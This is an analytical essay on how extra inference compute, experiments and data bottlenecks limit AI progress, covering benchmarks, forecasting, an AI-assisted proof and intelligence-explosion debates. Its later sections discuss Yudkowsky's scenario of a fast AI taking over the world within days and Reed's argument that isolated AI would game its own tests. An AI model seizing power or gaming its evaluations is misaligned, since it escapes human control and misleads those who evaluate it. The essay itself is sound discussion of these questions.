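A language model can spend more computation on a task by reasoning for longer, trying again or using tools. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though not every model on every benchmark. They plotted the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. For five benchmarks, they compared results under a typical limit from earlier tests with results under their own, much higher limit. The last two columns are calculated from their averages.

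| Benchmark | Token limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Extra tokens allowed per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.8 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 0.4 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 2.1 million |
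| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 52 million |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 31 million |

The token axis in their graphs is logarithmic, which means that equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from 1 million to 10 million tokens is as wide as the step from 10 million to 100 million. A straight line on such a graph looks like steady progress, but each equal gain takes ten times as many tokens as the one before. If the FrontierMath line stayed straight, the first 11.7 points would take 9 million extra tokens, the next 11.7 would take 90 million and the next 900 million. At any point along that line:

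> tokens needed for one more point ≈ 0.2 × tokens spent so far

At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, one more point would cost about $2 after a million tokens, $20 after ten million and $200 after a hundred million. Someone who values a point at $20 should stop at ten million. If tokens became a thousand times cheaper, the same person should continue to ten billion and gain another 35 points, provided the line stayed straight that far. The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%.

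The table's gains can also mislead where the range of limits is narrow. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its limit rose by only 37%. Its gain per tenfold increase was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

These averages need some caution. The FrontierMath average is based on 12 problems, and results varied widely between models. The curves also can't fall, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half of the runs, the model learned after each attempt whether its answer was correct, so it had new information as well as more thinking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no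 difference.

The point where accuracy levels off depends on the model as well as the task. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that open models' accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of computation and then levelled off, much earlier on school mathematics than on competition problems.

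A flat curve may also mean that the model didn't use the extra tokens. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and harmed one, but the average answer grew by only 2.9 tokens. The model had already stopped by itself, so the result is little evidence of what 3,000 more tokens of thought would have achieved. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models at limits from 1,000 tokens upwards. With a limit of 256,000, they used only about 4,800 to 18,100 on average, and the more concise models generally lost less when the limit was tight.

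Average accuracy can rise smoothly with more attempts even when individual questions respond very differently. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) had models answer mathematics questions up to 16 times and take a majority vote. The models got some questions right at the first attempt, improved steeply on others with more attempts, and got some wrong however many attempts they made. The researchers then trained a simple program to predict how many attempts each question should get. With this program, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5% using an average of 2.7 attempts per question, compared with 53.4% when attempts were allocated at random with an average of 3.0. Giving every question two attempts was no better than giving it one, since a second vote can only agree with the first or tie with it.

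*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to make such judgments while it works, by predicting at every token how good its answer will be and how much more it has to write. A program uses these predictions to decide which attempts to continue and whether to start new ones, weighing expected improvement against computation and delay. This is close to calculating the value of computation directly. The method raised accuracy by up to 12% over majority voting while using the same amount of computation or less on average.

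Some tasks require a minimum length of reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives such minimums for a simplified model of how language models work. The minimum grows in proportion to input size when the task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. GPT-5.2's reasoning grew in the same way, and its performance dropped sharply when its reasoning budget was too small.

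### A proof after 167 years

Mathematicians don't need new observations to prove a theorem, because the axioms and definitions are all the evidence there is. A mathematician who can't find a proof that exists therefore lacks only computation, but may have to think for a long time before getting a useful result.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes below any large number N differs from a known estimate by little more than the square root of N. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI, Claude. Lean's community certified it the next day,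 after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The primes had not changed since 1859, and the many new methods mathematicians had developed since then also came from thought rather than observation. For anyone who wanted a proof, 167 years of work produced only useful by-products until the last step. Someone following the myopic rule would never have started, because no single step was likely to complete the proof.

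Computers have already checked trillions of nontrivial zeros of the zeta function and found every one on the critical line. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore add little for someone who only has to bet on it, but a great deal for someone who needs certainty.

Lean also removes the danger of continuing to reason after reaching the right answer. It can check a finished proof without new evidence, so the reasoner knows when to stop.

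One success doesn't show how often such persistence succeeds. A fair estimate would include the computing time spent on conjectures that remain unsettled. The proof's length is also a poor measure of the thinking behind it. A version that appeared five days after the first has 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

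A long record of failure is therefore a weak reason to stop. It shows that the threshold lies beyond the effort and methods people have tried, but not how far beyond. The rule for thresholds can't settle whether to stop either, because nobody knows in advance how long the search for a famous proof will take.

### Forecasts and missing facts

A forecaster can't check an answer by calculating. The evidence usually leaves several outcomes possible, and only time shows which one happens.

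The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people with AI bots on questions about future events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that, on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals' lead was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

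On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving that outcome 61% and giving it 50%, while a 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.13% and 50%.

Results on ForecastBench, another forecasting test, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI models probably match superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

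Near-parity does not show that forecasting has reached a plateau. Two equally accurate forecasters can both fall far short of what their evidence supports, since people also leave much of their thinking unfinished. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but by 2021 the best engine's rating was 665 points above the highest any human had reached, according to figures from Thompson and colleagues. The best human play had been well below the limit of the game. Missing facts do limit how accurate forecasts can be, but nobody knows how near the professionals are to that limit.

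The shrinking gap also can't be attributed to longer thinking, because the bots of 2026 used newer models than those of 2025, and many bots look up news before they answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service and came 33rd of 1,130 in Metaculus's spring cup. An improvement in such a bot might come from better reasoning, more knowledge from training or better news.

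Evidence from prediction markets suggests that thought alone may add little on some questions. *The copier line* examines ForecastBench questions for which forecasters could see a market price, which summarises what many traders believe. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. This fits the case of the attacker whose good scout made the pattern in old records irrelevant. But the result doesn't prove that the price contains everything the evidence supports, because noise could hide a small advantage.

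Weather forecasting has a longer record of returns to computation. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an improvement of about a third of a degree in temperature forecasts three days ahead. The relationship is again a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing power. Satellites and other instruments also improved over those decades, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of computation.

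A clean test would give one model a fixed dossier of evidence, with no access to news or the outcome, and vary only the amount of reasoning. Researchers would score the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes a leaderboard on which every model gets the same prompt, but it compares different models rather than different amounts of reasoning by one model. If scores in a clean test kept rising with more reasoning, some of the remaining error would have to be a computation gap. If they levelled off, the cause might be missing facts or the model's way of reasoning, and researchers would have to try better methods on the same dossier to find out which.

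## Whether a fast mind could get the evidence it lacks

Outside such a test, a mind that had learned all it could from a dossier would look for more evidence. It might take seconds to decide what to look for, then wait years for the answer. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that people who expect a superhuman AI to solve every technical problem within days forget this wait. He calls their mistake thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

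His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Getting those data means experimenting on living things, which takes days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. Particle physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new without a collider. A simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which run at their usual speed.

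Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science and generate questions that no human would ask. He rejects the idea that it will produce instant results, and he seems right about that. His claim that the existing literature could reveal little is less convincing, because nobody has worked out everything it implies about ageing.

### How much can a few pictures reveal?

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues the opposite. On an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. They stop after a month and a half, having delivered about four million bits, and start again ten years later. Each burst encodes a picture of another universe, and people work out much of its physics from the first few. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that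 a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

He agrees that data can reveal only a limited amount, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But a little data can still reveal a lot, because twenty bits that each ruled out half would pick out one hypothesis from a million.

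A computational physicist replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. The gravity between two apples half a metre apart would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The essay gives a figure about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. A webcam could not detect the attraction, so its pictures would fit just as well if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, or if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from starlight bending near the Sun during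 an eclipse.

The essay includes pictures of an apple and some grass so that readers can look for relativity in them. Both are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Some commenters answered that Newton's theory and relativity predict the same fall for an apple, so the pictures don't favour Newton's. A mind would have to choose by simplicity, and relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation, though not as a computer program. Yudkowsky claimed only that the mind would consider relativity, not that it would know relativity was true. With enough computation, a fast mind might invent a hypothesis from very little data, but it would need observations to choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

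The story illustrates this. After ten years of work on the first picture, two theories are still in contention. The first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of flickering, are enough to favour one of them. The humans gain power over the message's much slower senders only after they access the senders' internet, read their physics papers and have their laboratories make things.

### A civilisation in a box

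Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he accepts that instruments seem to limit astronomy and high-energy physics more than thought does. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time, although smarter astronomers might get more from existing data or ask better questions. In mathematics, by contrast, he sees thinking speed as the only limit.

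He argues that instruments don't limit most research, because most laboratories close overnight, whereas observatories and colliders schedule every minute. But overnight closures show only that the equipment could be used more. Experiments may still limit the pace of research, since cell cultures keep growing and mice keep ageing after the researchers go home.

He then considers what would happen if slow instruments held back fast minds. Faster instruments would become a much better investment than they are now, when human researchers would be too slow to make full use of them. Building an instrument takes longer than rewriting a program, but a fast mind today would start with huge stores of data and laboratories that already make proteins to order. Yudkowsky suggests that if it could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular machines might follow very soon.

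In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, after training on structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Its success showed how much people could still learn from those measurements. It has not led to the molecular machines, but AlphaFold was built only to predict protein shapes and could not go on to design them.

Yudkowsky imagines a fast mind as a whole civilisation in a box with slow internet access, rather than as a spirit trapped in a statue. The civilisation extracts all it can from its data while planning the quickest way to get better tools. In a footnote he imagines an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains of waiting 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Kelly and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a fast mind would spend much of its time waiting, but they disagree about how long the wait would be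 for everyone else. That depends on how many experiments the mind needs and how long each one takes.

### Choosing what to observe

A mind can reduce the number of experiments by choosing them well. This makes thinking and observing complements, a term economists use for goods that are worth more together, such as a lock and its key. Goods are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, apply both terms to information. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, because each reveals much of what the other does. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither figure alone shows whether they are. In the simplest version of their definition, A and B are complements if:

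> V(A and B) − V(A) > V(B) − V(nothing)

V is the expected utility of the best choice given that information. The same comparison works if A is the result of a computation and B is an observation. For the attacker facing a hidden reserve, studying old records and sending a scout were substitutes. Suppose instead that the attacker can intercept an encrypted message naming the guarded route. Either intercepting the message or breaking the code alone leaves the chance of winning at 50%, but doing both raises it to 100%.

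Thinking can also show which observation to make. For example, a repair crew might know that one of a pipe's eight sections is blocked but have time to dig up only one. A pressure reading at any of the seven joints shows which side the blockage is on. Three readings at random joints divide the pipe into four stretches and show which stretch contains the blockage. The crew then has a 50% chance, on average, of digging in the right place. If the crew instead takes each reading at the middle of the stretch still in doubt, three readings always find the blocked section.

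| | No readings | Three readings |
|---|---|---|
| Joints chosen at random | 12.5% | 50% |
| Joints chosen well | 12.5% | 100% |

Working out where to measure doesn't help a crew without a gauge, but it raises a crew's chance of finding a blockage in a pipe by 50 percentage points if the crew can take three readings. The value of a computation therefore has to include any improvement in the experiments it leads to. In a pipe with 1,024 sections, for example, ten well-chosen readings always find the blockage, while ten random ones find it only about 1% of the time.

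In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley described how to choose experiments when the only aim is to learn. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains that the best experiment by his standard is the one with the highest expected information. When the aim is to make a decision, the most informative experiment may not be the most useful, just as Tuisov warns about computations.

Real experiments are harder to choose between than joints in a pipe, so a fast mind has more to do. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, used a model of the bacterium *E. coli* with 1,515 genes and 2,719 chemical reactions. Their program predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis about what a gene does. It then looks for cheap experiments that will rule out many hypotheses whatever the result, as a Guess Who? player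 looks for a question that splits the remaining faces in half. In tests on simulated data, it spent 90% less on optional nutrients than a program that chose experiments at random.

Similar methods have worked in a real laboratory. In *Active machine learning-driven experimentation to determine compound effects on protein patterns*, a program controlled robots and a microscope to learn how 48 chemical compounds affected the location of 48 proteins inside cells. It learned the effects accurately from 29% of the 2,304 possible experiments.

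The saving depends on which experiments are available. Ai and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, a learner that chooses its examples needs at most this fraction of the number that a random learner needs:

> ε / (ε + φ)

Here ε is the error the learner will tolerate, and φ is the share of remaining hypotheses that each chosen experiment is certain to eliminate. With a tolerated error of 5%, experiments that always eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses cut the number of experiments needed to about one eleventh. If the best experiments are certain to eliminate only 1%, the number is guaranteed to fall by only one sixth. Thinking harder about which experiment to run therefore helps little when every available experiment eliminates few hypotheses.

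### The waiting-time limit

Even well-chosen experiments take time. Suppose a project spends a fraction f of its time waiting for the world and the rest on thinking. If thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

> speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, the time spent thinking shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. A ten-year project that includes three years of waiting will still take three years if thought is instant, so it can become at most 3.3 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It also limits how much time extra copies of a mind can save.

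| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10× faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As thinking gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the time that remains. In the middle row, its share rises from 30% to 81% when thinking becomes ten times faster. Scientists may already be noticing something similar. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the study found that AI was less help in the laboratory.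 The survey doesn't measure f, but a backlog would grow if ideas were arriving faster than laboratories could test them.

Evidence is much easier to get in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that mathematicians can often check a candidate solution immediately and at negligible cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Institutions as well as biology cause delays in medicine. Teslo (2026) argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that regulation and clinical trials will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, however much money goes into speeding up the work before trials. Governments could shorten some of those delays, but they cannot make a disease progress faster to end a trial sooner.

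The limit of 1/f assumes that the waiting is fixed, but better thinking can reduce it. Suppose the three years of waiting in the ten-year project consist of equally long experiments, done one after another. If good choices make 71% of them unnecessary, as in the robot laboratory, the wait falls to about ten months and the limit rises from 3.3 to 11.5. A fast mind can also run experiments at the same time. Taking readings at all seven joints of the pipe at once would find the blockage in one round instead of three. Four of the seven readings would be unnecessary, but that might matter little to a mind that experiences each round as years.

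Faster instruments would also help, but they take time to build. An instrument that makes the project's experiments ten times faster but takes a year to build would cut the wait from three years to 1.3 and raise the limit to 7.7. If it takes three years to build, it comes too late for this project, although later projects may benefit.

Biology shows why such instruments may be slow to arrive. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, explains that the best way to study a white blood cell chasing bacteria is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once. Existing tools can be fast, leave the cell alive, or measure many things at once, but they can combine only two of these. Developing a tool that does all three would require experiments and prototypes, which would take time. For some questions, no instrument would be enough. A study of whether patients survive for five years takes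 five years unless researchers find an early sign that predicts survival, and they would need long studies, old or new, to show that the sign is reliable.

Simulation and analysis can sometimes replace part of the slow work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies a related limit in AI research, where humans do the tasks that AI cannot. With unlimited AI effort on all the other tasks, research output compared with that of the humans alone has a ceiling of:

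> (1/f)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

In this formula, f is the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. If extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all, σ is 0 and the ceiling is 1/f, as in the waiting problem. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises the ceiling from 3.3 to about 22 when humans must do 30% of the tasks. Nobody knows whether extra thinking can replace slow experiments as easily as a σ of 0.61 implies. According to Kelly, it cannot replace the collider at all in particle physics.

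### Could AI gather data quickly enough?

The same question comes up in a recent debate about AI. If AI systems took over AI research, they might improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. But they might still lack the data to learn anything else. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that a lack of data would slow them down but not stop them.

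He expects AI researchers in a data centre to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. They would develop it on digital tasks, but he argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Collecting the data would then be quick, because 1,000 people in each job could record about 300 years of experience in four months using screen recordings and head cameras.

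Davidson also examines obstacles within AI research. Today's models learned current techniques from millions of human explanations and examples, which would not exist for techniques AI had just invented. Models better than human experts would also have to produce their own training examples, since experts could no longer supply better ones. He thinks these obstacles would lengthen each stage, but that each would still be shorter than the one before. For example, stages of four months and one month might become six months and six weeks. He would be surprised if the obstacles more than doubled the length of the explosion, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

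Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, had argued a few months earlier that for most tasks the necessary data do not exist. There is plenty of written advice about negotiating, for instance, but hardly any record of the steps people took and how they turned out. Even an algorithm that learns from very little data needs some. Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because customers and opponents reveal what they want only by acting. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. He argues that an isolated AI would get better at its own tests without getting much better at the tasks they represent. He notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of repairs to real programs.

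Davidson agrees that AI would need real-world data to learn real-world work. The dispute is mostly about how long collecting it would take. His 300 years of experience would come from recording a thousand people for four months, so they would include no example of anything that takes longer. That may be enough to learn how to process insurance claims, but not to learn which business strategies succeed after five years. Old records could help if they exist and their owners agree to share them. Davidson expects AI companies to buy access or offer exclusive deals, though he admits that firms might refuse.

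One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that an intelligence explosion would begin before AI learned as efficiently as people. The reader argues that good research judgment has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning from few examples. Some AI researchers worry about data more generally. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants in five interviews described its quality or quantity as a binding constraint.

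*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, 2026) concludes that the constraint varies by field. AI systems can quickly test changes to their own software, but advances in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. AI research also involves waiting, since a large training run can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of that wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these delays would slow progress, so f is unknown even for AI research.
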